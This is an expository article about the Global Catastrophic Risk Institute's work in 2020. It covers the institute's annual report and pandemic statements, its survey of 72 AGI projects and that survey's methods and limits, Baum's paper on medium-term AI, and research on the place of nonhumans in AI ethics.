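# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2020: AGI survey, AI ethics and mentoring

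## The institute and its report on 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small nonprofit, nonpartisan think tank in the United States. Its staff study events that could badly harm or destroy human civilization and look for practical ways to reduce the danger. According to GCRI, Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with threats to civilization, describes Baum as an engineer and geographer and says GCRI was founded late that year. GCRI runs as a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a public charity that serves as its fiscal sponsor.

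A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would severely harm human civilization worldwide, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or a disaster with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People in the field disagree about how severe the harm must be. Baum (2015) wrote that GCRI concentrates on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, so its usage is close to what others call existential risk.

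The terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "narrow AI" also recur in the institute's work on AI. *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) defines AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Narrow AI handles one task or a limited set of tasks, such as playing chess or recognizing faces.

### A remote staff of a few people

GCRI has always worked remotely, with no central office. A handful of people ran it in 2020. Baum was executive director, a post he still held in July 2026 (Baum, 2026), and Barrett was director of research. Robert de Neufville, a political scientist, had worked with the institute since 2013 and directed its communications since 2016, according to GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021), though his first full-time year was 2019. McKenna Fitzgerald joined in the spring of 2020 as project manager and research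 assistant. She came from the Consulate General of Israel in San Francisco, where she had arranged partnerships on AI between government, universities and industry, according to de Neufville in the *May Newsletter*. GCRI also had a special advisor on government affairs, Jared Brown, and a number of outside collaborators, some of whom it paid for part-time or temporary work.

GCRI had a wide research agenda for so few people. Its *2019 Annual Report* (2019) lists seven topics: the aftermath of a global catastrophe, AI, nanotechnology, nuclear war, risk and decision analysis, "solutions and strategy", and the comparison of different risks. Funding largely determined which of these it worked on. Baum wrote in the report that he would especially welcome money for comparing risks, but that most donors pay for work on a specific one. AI was again the largest topic for 2020 because a donor, Gordon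 Irlam, had given GCRI money for AI work.

### The year-end report and the pandemic

Toward the end of 2020, GCRI (2020) published Baum's account of the year, now titled *2020 Annual Report*. He grouped the year's accomplishments into research, outreach, community support and organization development. Community support was mainly a program that advised newcomers to the field. Baum had set two goals for organization development, more administrative capacity and a larger network of collaborators, and he counted hiring Fitzgerald as the main step toward the first.

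COVID-19 is the context for the whole report. When it was written, the disease had killed more than a million people, and Baum expected it to go on disrupting meetings, daily work and possibly donations through much of 2021. GCRI had suffered less than most because it had no office to close. Baum also thought the pandemic had created a "rare window of opportunity" in which society was acutely aware of catastrophic risk, and he wanted the institute to turn that awareness into work on every kind of global catastrophe. He offered no evidence that fear of a virus carries over to nuclear war or AI, beyond his impression that interest had grown.

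Baum, de Neufville and Barrett had already signed a statement on the pandemic in the spring, when the death toll was a little above 80,000. In it, GCRI said it had no expertise in pandemics and referred readers to epidemiologists and public health specialists. The three thought they could contribute analysis of questions that span multiple risks, such as how the world should handle a second catastrophe that struck during the first.

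The signatories also asked whether COVID-19 was a global catastrophe. Under the loosest definition, an event that killed one person on each continent would qualify. Definitions in the research literature more often require something like the death of a quarter of humanity or the collapse of civilization, and they judged that COVID-19 would probably never meet these. An intermediate definition describes a global biological catastrophe as an event that does sustained, catastrophic damage to governments, economies, societies or global security. Both the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 could meet this definition.

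The spring statement called the pandemic the most severe global *event* in decades, but by November Baum was calling it the most severe global *catastrophe*. The year-end report is more careful, calling it "by some definitions, a global catastrophe". The choice of word matters to his argument about the window of opportunity, because it is more natural to treat COVID-19 as a warning about nuclear war and other catastrophes if it clearly belongs to the same class.

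In the spring statement, the signatories warned that a future pandemic could be worse, since the related coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS killed a much larger share of the people they infected. They said governments would have done better to listen to the specialists who had foreseen an outbreak of this kind. Because many people will ignore experts anyway, the signatories argued that researchers must consider the attitudes and constraints of those who would have to act, as well as what would reduce a risk in principle.

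GCRI issued a second statement in June 2020, on racism, after the killings of Ahmaud Arbery, George Floyd and Breonna Taylor and the protests that followed. GCRI's *June Newsletter* summarized its position that racism and global catastrophic risk are both large-scale problems, with moral and practical links between them. The year-end report connects the statement to a plan to make the field more diverse through the advising program.

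### Seven publications, three of them on AI

Baum listed seven publications "so far in 2020": four journal papers, a book review and two essays for general readers. Three are about AI. One covers "medium-term" AI, meaning AI in the period between present systems and AGI. Another covers what AI could do for research, and the third covers what it would take for a machine to master language.

In *Artificial Interdisciplinarity*, which appeared online in 2020 and in a 2021 issue of *Philosophy & Technology*, Baum starts from a difficulty of his own trade. Work on global catastrophic risk draws on public policy, ethics and the social sciences, on astronomy for asteroids and on computer science for AI, and no one masters them all. GCRI's summary of *Artificial Interdisciplinarity* breaks the difficulty into four parts:

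- Disciplines differ in their terms, their ways of thinking and their standards for good research.
- The relevant literature is too large for any one person to read.
- Peer reviewers seldom know every field that a paper or grant proposal combines.
- Lessons from one interdisciplinary problem rarely reach people who work on a similar one.

AI already helped with some of this in 2020. Search engines found papers and reviewers across fields, and machine learning tools mapped the literature on a topic. One project used a custom neural network to recommend publications on catastrophic risk. Baum wanted systems that could also interpret texts, translate ideas from one discipline into the language of another, and carry insights between topics. An AGI might do all of this at least as well as a human, but it might not exist for a long time and might be dangerous even if its builders confined it to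 answering questions. He therefore proposed building systems of intermediate ability, which could bring much of the benefit without the hazards of AGI.

The book review discusses the limits of the technology more directly. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, had argued in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2019) that deep learning, the statistical technique behind most recent progress in AI, could never master human language. Deep learning finds patterns in large bodies of data, so in Collins's view it fails where data are scarce or a situation is new. In one demonstration, he used Google Translate to translate a cricket phrase, "I field at short leg", into another language and back. The phrase survived translation through Hindi or Afrikaans, because those languages have many cricket-playing speakers and so provide many examples to learn from. Through French, it came back as "I plant with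 short leg". Baum repeated the test with Chinese and got "I am in short leg field". He remarked that even an American who knows nothing about cricket can tell this is wrong, because a verb has become a noun.

Collins's remedy was to embed AI in human society, much as a sociologist lives among the people he studies. He had done this himself with gravitational-wave physicists, until they could no longer tell his answers from a colleague's. He wanted to measure success in AI with a demanding version of the same imitation game, using skilled judges and long conversations.

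Baum valued the outsider's perspective, but his main criticisms of the book were that Collins engaged little with current AI techniques, especially the alternatives to deep learning, and treated AI as a scientific puzzle while neglecting its effects on society. Baum thought Collins was "probably correct" about deep learning and language but disagreed with him about embedding. About a decade earlier, Baum had asked AGI experts whether advanced AI would need a robotic body, a virtual one or only a text or voice interface, and most had answered that a text or voice interface would probably be enough.

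Deep learning systems that learned mostly from text now translate, converse and reason about unfamiliar situations with great fluency. This refutes Collins's central claim and Baum's cautious endorsement of it, and confirms the view of the experts who expected a text interface to suffice. It also makes outdated Baum's premise in the paper on interdisciplinary research that interpreting and translating ideas across fields might require breakthroughs beyond the AI paradigms of the day.

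### Asteroids and missing preparations

The remaining papers and essays are closer to the institute's older interests. *Accounting for violent conflict risk in planetary defense decisions*, published in *Acta Astronautica*, concerns the defense of Earth against asteroids, comets and meteors. Baum identifies three connections between this work and the risk of war. Planetary defense can serve as a model of how the world successfully manages a shared risk. Nuclear explosives are one means of deflecting or breaking up an incoming object. Finally, the explosion when an object strikes can look like an attack, which might set off a violent response.

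Using nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids presents the hardest choice, because keeping them ready might make nuclear war more likely. In a 2019 paper, GCRI had found that asteroids may pose a much smaller risk than nuclear war, but that a deflection program could still reduce the total risk. The later paper argues more broadly that people making any planetary defense decision should consider its effects on conflict as well as the chance of a collision.

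Both essays discuss why the United States and other countries were unprepared for COVID-19. *The unthinkable is possible*, in *California Magazine*, attributes this to incentives. Specialists had known for some time that a new coronavirus could pass from animals to people and cause a pandemic, but decision-makers gain too little from preparing for a disaster that has not yet begun. By the time the need is obvious, it may be too late, so society has to commit resources while the catastrophe still seems remote.

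Jared Brown made a narrower case in *War on the Rocks*, a publication on defense and security. He wrote about the Defense Production Act, a US law from the Korean War era that gives the president powers over industrial production in an emergency. Brown had helped write the main report on the act at the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. He argued that the executive branch improvised in applying the act to the pandemic because administrations of both parties had failed to adapt it to the threats of this century. His essay gives a concrete example of the general complaint about incentives.

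### How to put a number on an existential catastrophe

The last of the seven publications is part of an exchange about how to estimate the probability of global catastrophes. Such catastrophes are rare and the worst have never happened, so researchers cannot calculate their probability from a record of past events. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood*, reviewed ten methods that people use instead. They observed that useful techniques were scattered across different fields: conservation biologists had refined structured ways of questioning experts, and intelligence analysts had developed successful forecasting methods. They found no single best method, but they did find that existential risk researchers often kept citing figures from poor applications of a method when better ones were available.

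Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, welcomed the survey and explained how the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on the severity of the events that might cause one. To use invented numbers, if the chance of a nuclear war this century were 10 percent, and one such war in twenty were severe enough to end civilization, the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route would be 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent. An estimate of the first number alone is of little use for estimating the product. Baum also discussed two complications: catastrophes unfold at different speeds, and several may be under way at once. A society that could survive either of two disasters alone might not survive both together.

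Baum then reviewed the ten methods and found that easier methods tend to give worse results. Better numbers require more research, which raises the question of when they are worth the effort. He thought the issue was important because many decisions could depend on how researchers quantify these risks.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) replied in July in *Existential Risk Assessment*, broadly agreeing but with three reservations. One was that "existential catastrophe" can be a value judgment as well as a description, so two people may disagree about its probability because they disagree about which losses would count. Another was that the right kind of probability claim depends on the context.

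In the remaining point, the one most relevant to Baum's conclusion, they accepted that there is a tradeoff between rigor and ease of use but held that the field could easily improve on both. The two positions are compatible. A researcher who already uses the best method available for a given amount of effort must put in more effort to get a better estimate, as Baum maintained. But if many researchers are using methods badly, as the original survey found, they can get better estimates with little extra effort by choosing and applying methods more carefully.

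### Outreach, and two projects absent from the list

The pandemic moved GCRI's talks online. Its staff spoke to the AGI-20 conference, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Duke Center on Risk. They also approached two bodies with influence over AI policy: the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that was developing a technical standard on AI governance, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government. Baum called the year's policy outreach a success, but he named no provision or recommendation that came from it. The IEEE work continued in 2021, when GCRI had two members in the expert group drafting a standard on how organizations should govern AI.

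The list of seven publications does not include GCRI's survey of AGI projects or any paper by Andrea Owe, the ethicist who worked with Baum on the place of animals, ecosystems and other nonhumans in AI ethics. GCRI reported the survey and three of Owe's papers as new publications a year later. Both lines of work were under way in 2020, when Fitzgerald led the survey and Owe did contract work on AI ethics.

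The institute's newsletters fit this order of events. The opening of the 2020 *November Newsletter*, headed "Year in Review", is about the pandemic and mentions neither the survey nor Owe. GCRI announced the *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* after that issue and put the survey in the title of its January 2021 newsletter. In the February newsletter, GCRI welcomed Owe to the staff.

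## The 2020 survey of AGI projects

In 2020, GCRI tried to list every project working to build AGI. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Seth Baum collected most of the data between June and September, with money from Gordon Irlam's foundation, and GCRI released the results as a technical report. They were updating a survey that Baum had done alone, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), which had found 45 projects. Earlier surveys had compared technical designs, using selected examples. Baum wanted a complete list because anyone who writes policy for AGI developers needs to know which countries and institutions those developers work in.

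Some of the survey's questions came from a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues of a race in which each team can gain speed by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger grows when there are more teams, each team strongly prefers its own AGI to a rival's, and the teams are about equally capable. The survey's researchers therefore counted the projects, compared their goals and estimated their size as a rough proxy for capability.

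### Finding and coding the projects

The researchers began with the 2017 list, older technical surveys and their own knowledge. They searched the web and Google Scholar, and read three years of both the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and the AGI conference proceedings. They also used three new sources: the company database Crunchbase, the code-sharing site GitHub, and suggestions from readers of the first survey.

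A project qualified if it described itself as building AGI, or if it did research toward something that people regard as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. Computer simulations of whole brains counted. The researchers excluded groups that worked only on deep learning, unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one and they would have dominated the results. They also set aside 39 projects that used terms such as "AGI" in their profiles, some perhaps to attract attention, but showed little sign of working on it.

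The survey counted a project as active in 2020 if it had a visible update from 2018 to 2020. A paper, blog post or website change was enough, even if it showed no progress. Projects that closed during those three years still counted, so the 2020 list includes Uber AI Labs, which Uber had shut down during the pandemic.

The researchers then coded each project on seven attributes, sorting what they had read about it into fixed categories. The table gives the possible codes and the ones they assigned to OpenAI.

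| Attribute | Possible codes | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Academic, government, nonprofit, private corporation, public corporation, none | Nonprofit and private corporation |
| Open-source code | Yes, restricted (on request), no | Yes |
| Military connections | Yes, no, unspecified | Unspecified |
| Nationality | One lead country, plus any partner countries | US, no partners |
| Stated goals | Animal welfare, ecocentrism (benefit to ecosystems), humanitarianism, intellectualism (advancing knowledge), profit, transhumanism (benefit to enhanced or artificial beings), unspecified | Humanitarian |
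| Engagement on safety | Active, moderate, dismissive, unspecified | Active |
| Size | Five steps, from small (about 5 full-time staff or fewer) to large (about 50 or more) | Large |

OpenAI received two institution codes because it began as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a company with a cap on profits. It received a "yes" for sharing code because it had put some online, and any code related to AGI was enough. Its goal code was based on its promise to spread the benefits of AGI widely. The researchers coded it as active on safety because it had made safe AGI part of its mission and worked on safety with DeepMind, Google's AI company in London.

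Some of these codes are debatable. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, but the researchers recorded a profit motive only where a project stated one. They listed DeepMind as a partner institution of OpenAI but did not list the United Kingdom as a partner country, although their rules allowed them to count a partner's location. They acknowledged that other people might code the same material differently, especially the goals, and published their reasons and links for each project so that readers could check the coding.

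### From 45 projects to 72

The new search found 25 projects that had existed in 2017 but were missing from the first survey. Together with the original 45, that made 70 projects active in 2017. By 2020, 13 of these were no longer active, which left 57. Another 15 had started since, for a total of 72. Project leaders were based in 23 countries, or 37 when partners and branch offices are included.

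The published total rose by 60 percent in three years, which could reflect growth in the field, better searching, or both. To separate the two, the researchers kept three datasets and applied the 2020 coding rules to all of them.

| | Found by the 2017 survey | Active in 2017, as known in 2020 | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
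| Academic projects | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Code openly available | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Humanitarian goal | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectual goal | 23 | 28 | 26 |

The difference between the first two columns comes from the wider search, and the difference between the last two comes mostly from changes over time. The number of private corporations rose by 28 overall, but 21 of those were companies that Baum had missed in 2017. The share of projects with open code fell from 56 to 46 percent, entirely because of the wider search.

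The number of academic projects actually fell, from 21 to 15, which the researchers attributed mainly to project leaders retiring or moving on to other work. They expected more losses because senior academics led several of the remaining projects.

Of the 39 projects new to the survey, 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader. The researchers calculated that the 2017 methods would have found only the other 13. With the 33 projects that remained from the original list, the total would have been 46, almost the same as in 2017.

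The comparison is still slightly uneven because the 2017 figures benefit from hindsight. Six of the projects active that year had no public presence until later, so no search at the time could have found them. The researchers guessed that about six more were similarly invisible in 2020, and they called their count of 72 a lower bound.

### Goals, safety and nationality

Thirty-eight of the 72 projects said they wanted to benefit humanity, and 26 said they wanted to advance knowledge. Some gave both goals, and the researchers could not identify any goal for 18. Only three projects mentioned animal welfare, and only three mentioned ecosystems. GCRI later used these figures to measure how much attention AGI developers paid to nonhumans.

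Eighteen projects were active on safety, meaning they had some dedicated effort. Another 12 acknowledged the issue without working on it, and four dismissed it. Jeffrey Hawkins, who led the brain-inspired project HTM, had written that he did not see "machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity". The researchers found no position for the remaining 38.

Nine projects had military connections, under a broad definition that a single research grant could satisfy. Most of the nine were doing basic science. The main exceptions were Cyc, whose parent company had a $25 million contract to analyze terrorism for the US military, and Soar, whose spinoff company advertised military applications. No project in the public record suggested that a military was pursuing AGI for a major strategic purpose.

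The United States led 32 projects and China led five. Including partnerships, China took part in nine, six of which also involved the United States. The researchers saw this as a sign of cooperation more than rivalry.

Most projects were small (30) or small to medium (23). Only four were large: DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects led from Lausanne (Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project). The largest had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest.

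In its summary of the survey, GCRI described three clusters:

- corporate projects that are active on safety and want to benefit humanity;
- academic projects that are not active on safety and want to advance knowledge, several of them with US military research funding;
- small private companies that are not active on safety and have a variety of goals.

The survey data only weakly support the first two clusters. Of the projects based purely in companies, 19 of 42 (45 percent) engaged with safety, meaning they were active or moderate on it, compared with 5 of 13 purely academic projects (38 percent). If one more of those 13 had engaged, the academic share would have been the higher one. Engagement differed somewhat more by goal, with 11 of 20 purely humanitarian projects (55 percent) engaging with safety, compared with 4 of 11 purely intellectual ones (36 percent).

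The researchers saw a loose consensus among the projects that AGI should serve humanity, advance knowledge or both. They worried that most projects neglected safety and that the many companies among them might put profit first. But they thought a dangerous race might be avoidable, because the projects had similar goals, were mostly in the US and allied countries, and often shared staff or parent organizations. DeepMind and OpenAI, for example, did safety research together.

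The researchers based their policy advice on where the projects were and who ran them. Most projects, including all the large ones, were in the US or friendly countries, so a fairly small group of governments could regulate most of the field. Companies needed better corporate governance and perhaps financial incentives, and universities could set up boards to review risky research. Open-source code made all these measures harder to apply, because anyone anywhere could build on it. There were no large government projects, so the researchers expected governments to act mainly as regulators.

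### Weaknesses of the method

The researchers relied on what projects published about themselves. Forty-five of the 72 projects were at least partly in for-profit corporations, but only three stated profit as a goal. Others advertised AGI as a business product without calling profit a goal, and three explicitly rejected profit as a goal. The survey is therefore much better evidence of how developers presented themselves than of what they wanted. This also applies to the apparent consensus on benefiting humanity, because a company has good reasons to announce that goal whatever its motives. Even sincere developers may mean different things by benefiting humanity, such as prosperity or freedom.

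The safety codes have a related problem, because the "active" code covered very different kinds of work. Cyc qualified as active because a partner company promised its software would explain its reasoning. Susaro, a small company, qualified by claiming its systems would be almost impossible to make unfriendly, although its leader had dismissed a whole class of AGI disaster scenarios as incoherent. DeepMind and OpenAI received the same code for joint technical research.

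The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) later applied a stricter test, examining whether companies had published a plan for keeping advanced AI under control. OpenAI had committed to pausing development or deployment if its safeguards proved inadequate, but the reviewers found no public quantitative safety plan. They found regular updates to research and planning at Google DeepMind, but no explicit strategy for keeping AGI under control. Both companies would still have counted as "active" under GCRI's definition.

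The researchers also searched only in English and warned that they were especially likely to have missed projects that work in other languages. This makes the figure of five Chinese-led projects less reliable than the American figure. It also weakens the policy argument, which depends on most developers being in the US and allied countries.

The most serious problem is that the survey counts every project equally. MARAGI, a programmer's project on GitHub, has the same weight in the totals as DeepMind. Of the 39 projects new to the survey, 37 were in the two smallest size classes, and the researchers said the new trends might therefore concern only a small part of all AGI work. The finding that most projects neglected safety also depends on this equal weighting. Of the four large projects, DeepMind and OpenAI were active on safety, and the two Lausanne brain projects had no identifiable position.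 DeepMind and OpenAI were also the closest to the later advances in AI, so the share of projects that neglected safety is a poor measure of how much of the work did.

Counting every project equally also hid changes within projects. OpenAI's 2020 entry differs from its 2017 entry in only one of the seven attributes, the type of institution, although OpenAI had since obtained a billion dollars from Microsoft and released GPT-3, the language model from which ChatGPT descends. The finding of "little change" from 2017 to 2020 fairly describes the number and kinds of projects, but the survey was not designed to detect the most important growth, which was within individual projects.

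Finally, the rule on deep learning excluded much of the work that turned out to be relevant. For example, the researchers left out Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023, because it concentrated on narrow AI and machine learning. They recognized this risk, writing that the landscape would look "substantially different" if AGI could come from deep learning, and they named this as an important question for future research. Systems based on deep learning have since become by far the most general AI.

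### When AGI research pays for itself

In the 2017 survey, Baum had introduced the idea of synergy between AGI research and profit, which exists when long-term work on AGI also makes money in the short term. Each step toward AGI then helps pay for the next. A company without this synergy must fund AGI from other income or from patient investors, and it has a reason to turn to narrower products. Baum and his colleagues thought this synergy would determine how much AGI research companies did and how willing they were to accept restrictive regulation.

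Developers disagreed about whether such synergy was possible. A founder of Vicarious, an AI company in San Francisco, expected "plenty of value created in the interim" on the way to AGI. The team behind WILLIAM, a small Ukrainian project, thought that chasing short-term profit would hinder long-term work. Speakers on a panel covered in Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* also doubted that private industry would achieve AGI. They wanted public money to support the early research and private investors to join once AGI looked feasible.

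In 2020 the researchers found only "hints" of synergy. The number of private corporations had risen from 32 to 39, but the researchers noted that general enthusiasm for AI could explain the increase equally well.

Companies have since invested on a scale not anticipated in the survey. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the world's largest companies are putting several times the cost of the Apollo program into AI. Apollo cost about $250 billion in 2020 dollars. Most of these companies' general systems have been assistants that do what a user asks, which helps explain the investment. Companies can sell an assistant long before anyone has built an AGI, and the same research improves both. The spending shows only that companies expect a return, so it does not prove synergy in Baum's strict sense of short-term profit. But it does refute the panel's prediction that private industry would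 hold back until governments had paid for the early work.

### Amazon, Apple and the military

The researchers looked closely at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter and found no AGI project at any of them. They considered this notable because these large technology companies had so much money. They added that Apple was known for secrecy. Amazon no longer belongs on the list, as it announced in December 2024 a San Francisco laboratory with AGI in its name.

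The conclusion about the military is also out of date. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Under GCRI's broad definition, such a contract would change OpenAI's military code from "unspecified" to "yes". It would not show that the department was trying to build AGI for strategic dominance, which was the researchers' concern. They had cautioned that a serious program of this kind would probably be secret, so their method could not have ruled one out.

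### Later use, and no third survey

Other writers soon cited the survey's total of 72 projects. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), a paper on building AGI by imitating the structure of the brain, gave the figure as "at least 72 projects" and noted that most of the 15 new ones came from the private sector. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission on the United Nations website, Glenn cited 72 projects in 37 countries. He left out the survey's caveat that this was a minimum and used the number while arguing that governments and companies were already in a "Great AGI Race". The survey gives little support to that argument, since the researchers found no large government project and several signs of cooperation. *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation Ecosystem* (2026) still lists the survey among its references.

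GCRI does not appear to have repeated the 2020 survey. In November 2025, its web page on AGI listed only the surveys of 2017 and 2020. The researchers had suggested studying people who work on AGI safety as well as those who build AGI, and *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) does something close to this by estimating that AI safety has 620 full-time technical staff.

Studies of AGI developers can now concentrate on far fewer organizations. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) has sections on OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were two of the four large projects in 2020. Anthropic was not on GCRI's list because former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021.

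## Medium-term AI and the place of nonhumans in AI ethics

GCRI's main contributions to AI ethics in this period concern two neglected topics, medium-term AI and nonhumans. Baum's May 2020 paper covers medium-term AI. Owe did contract research on nonhumans that year, which she and Baum published in 2021.

### The dispute over near-term and long-term AI

People who worry about the effects of AI disagree about which AI deserves attention. Some focus on current and near-future systems, and on problems such as biased algorithms, data privacy and self-driving car accidents. Others focus on much more capable systems that might one day transform or endanger the world. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called these camps "presentists" and "futurists".

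Presentists stress what is certain and urgent. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, for example, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Futurists stress what is at stake and often cite I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it told them how to keep it under control.

Earlier attempts to reconcile the camps, including Baum's, had pointed to practical steps that both could support. For example, research that makes current systems safer may also make later ones safer. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum (2020) instead looked for a period that both camps would consider important.

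### Defining the medium term

Baum listed six ways to place AI on a scale from near to long term: by date, feasibility, certainty, capability, size of impact and urgency. He defined the near term by feasibility and the long term by capability, because presentists tend to argue about feasibility and futurists about capability. Near-term AI already exists, or developers are working on it and have a clear path to deployment without major research breakthroughs. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI falls between the two.

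These definitions do not always match actual dates. The US Air Force plans to fly the B-52H bomber through the 2050s, and an algorithm installed in 2020 would still count as near-term AI if it were running then. Long-term AI could arrive early, since some surveyed researchers expected human-level AI quite soon.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), Edward Parson and colleagues had defined the medium term by its effects, as a period in which AI might transform societies while remaining mostly under human control. Baum considered this reasonable for studying governance, but he wanted definitions that reflected the dispute between the camps.

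His "medium-term AI hypothesis" is that some intermediate period is important by both presentist and futurist standards. Autonomous weapons show how this could be true. Critics object that AI cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians. Medium-term AI might be able to, so presentists who care about the issue have a reason to look ahead. Futurists have a reason to care about autonomous weapons because an arms race over them could continue into the development of AGI.

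The hypothesis could also be false. The medium term might be a "dead zone", too speculative for presentists and too insignificant for futurists. Baum thought the answer depended mainly on how far today's techniques and social issues persist until AGI arrives, since more continuity would make the camps' interests more likely to overlap.

Baum distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the empirical version, real presentists and futurists would agree on reflection that the medium term is important. In the normative version, they *should* agree, given their values. He wrote that the empirical version matters more for ending the dispute, but he tested only the normative one and consulted nobody from either camp. He also left medium-term AI techniques to people with more expertise in computer science, which is a serious gap because the continuity of techniques is half of what he needed to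 establish.

### Four areas, with mixed results

Baum found the strongest support in governance, because institutions often outlast the circumstances that produced them. The permanent members of the UN Security Council still reflect the outcome of the Second World War. In 2020 governments were setting up institutions for AI, including the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France had proposed. Its early documents covered privacy, human rights and the future of work but gave no sign of interest in AGI. Baum thought futurists could change that by taking part. The partnership has lasted, though in 2024 it merged its work with that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

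The evidence on collective action was ambiguous. The problem here is that all developers might be better off if everyone were careful, while each can gain by cutting corners. Social scientists recognize three broad solutions, and Baum saw difficulties with each:

- **Government regulation.** States are unlikely to surrender sovereignty to a strong global regime, and even a modest treaty would be hard to negotiate.
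- **Private ownership.** The owner of a resource can protect it by restricting access. This is difficult with software but easier with advanced chips, which come from a few large factories. Chipmakers, however, would gain little from safety that mostly benefits other people.
- **Self-organization.** Developers had formed groups such as the Partnership on AI, which promotes ethical principles, but these were too young to judge. Baum took encouragement from the partnership's first Chinese member, Baidu, which left within weeks of his paper's publication.

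On corporate development, Baum left open the main question of whether AGI research and profit would reinforce each other. He warned that AI companies might fight regulation as tobacco and fossil fuel companies had, by paying nominally independent think tanks to cast doubt on the risks. He cited an article from the Center for Data Innovation about an "unchecked techno-panic" as a possible parallel, but he could not determine the center's ties to industry and made no accusation.

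Baum found some support in the military, which plans decades ahead and had already commissioned a report on AGI. He argued that armed forces can favor caution because they need reliable weapons, but that this depends on peace. Larry Schuette of the US Office of Naval Research had made the same point when an interviewer asked whether the United States would go on opposing autonomous weapons. He replied, "Is it December eighth or December sixth?" The country had opposed unrestricted submarine warfare until the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, and then adopted it at once.

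### Four dimensions in place of two camps

Baum kept the division into periods and drew attention to the middle one. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, wanted researchers to rely on the division less. They argued that it mixes up four separate choices, each a matter of degree:

| Dimension | The choice facing a researcher |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems or much more advanced ones |
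| Impacts | Immediate effects on society or effects far in the future |
| Certainty | Well-understood issues or speculative ones |
| Extremity | Effects of every size or mainly the largest |

Separating capabilities from impacts draws attention to the long-term effects of present-day AI, which the two-camp picture obscures. For example, a biased algorithm already in use could entrench inequality for generations. Baum's framework makes such cases harder to see because he compared how each period's AI affects society in that period. He acknowledged that effects can last longer but did not include this in his analysis.

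Prunkl and Whittlestone also blamed the division into two camps for misunderstandings. They gave the example of Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had tried to rebut the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing experts who did not expect it soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. But the example is weak evidence against the label "long-term", since the label should, if anything, have made clear that Bostrom was not predicting an early arrival. The four dimensions describe a research project more precisely, but they are less useful for Baum's practical aim of finding a subject on which both camps would work.

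### The medium term after 2020

Baum drew his boundaries in 2019 and 2020, and progress since then has made both hard to apply. Today's general-purpose AI systems came largely from refining techniques that existed in 2020 and applying them on a far larger scale. These systems arguably count as near-term AI if the term means AI that needs no major breakthrough, but not if it means AI with a clear path to deployment, since few people in 2020 could see that path. The upper boundary is also unclear, because the same systems outperform most people at many intellectual tasks but still fail at some easy ones. One could reasonably say that the medium term is under way, that it has ended, or that it hardly existed as a separate period.

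The normative version of the hypothesis has held up better than the definition. A single language model now raises the presentists' concerns about bias, privacy and jobs as well as the futurists' concerns about losing control. But this shared subject was not enough to reconcile the two camps. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, all known for their work on the harms of current AI, replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms already taking place.

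### The argument for valuing nonhumans

*Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Owe and Baum, 2021) starts with what it means to value something for its own sake. A government that protects a forest only because people need clean water values it as a means. Giving the forest moral consideration means holding that it matters apart from its use to people. Someone can fail to give nonhumans moral consideration by denying that they matter in this way, or by never thinking about them.

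They then show that the issue has practical consequences. In a summary of the paper, Owe (2021) points out that AI can help protect wildlife but also consumes energy and materials in ways that harm the natural world. It may also reproduce human prejudices against animals. Research in ecolinguistics, the study of language and the environment, has found that English is biased in favor of humans, and a system trained on English text could absorb that bias.

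Owe and Baum then measured how much attention nonhumans received in AI ethics. They drew on an existing collection of AI principles, two scholarly anthologies, and the goals that Baum had recorded for AGI projects in 2017.

| Material | Total | No attention to nonhumans |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of AI ethics principles | 84 | 76 (90%) |
| AGI projects | 45 | 40 (89%) |
| Chapters of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* | 44 | 38 (86%) |
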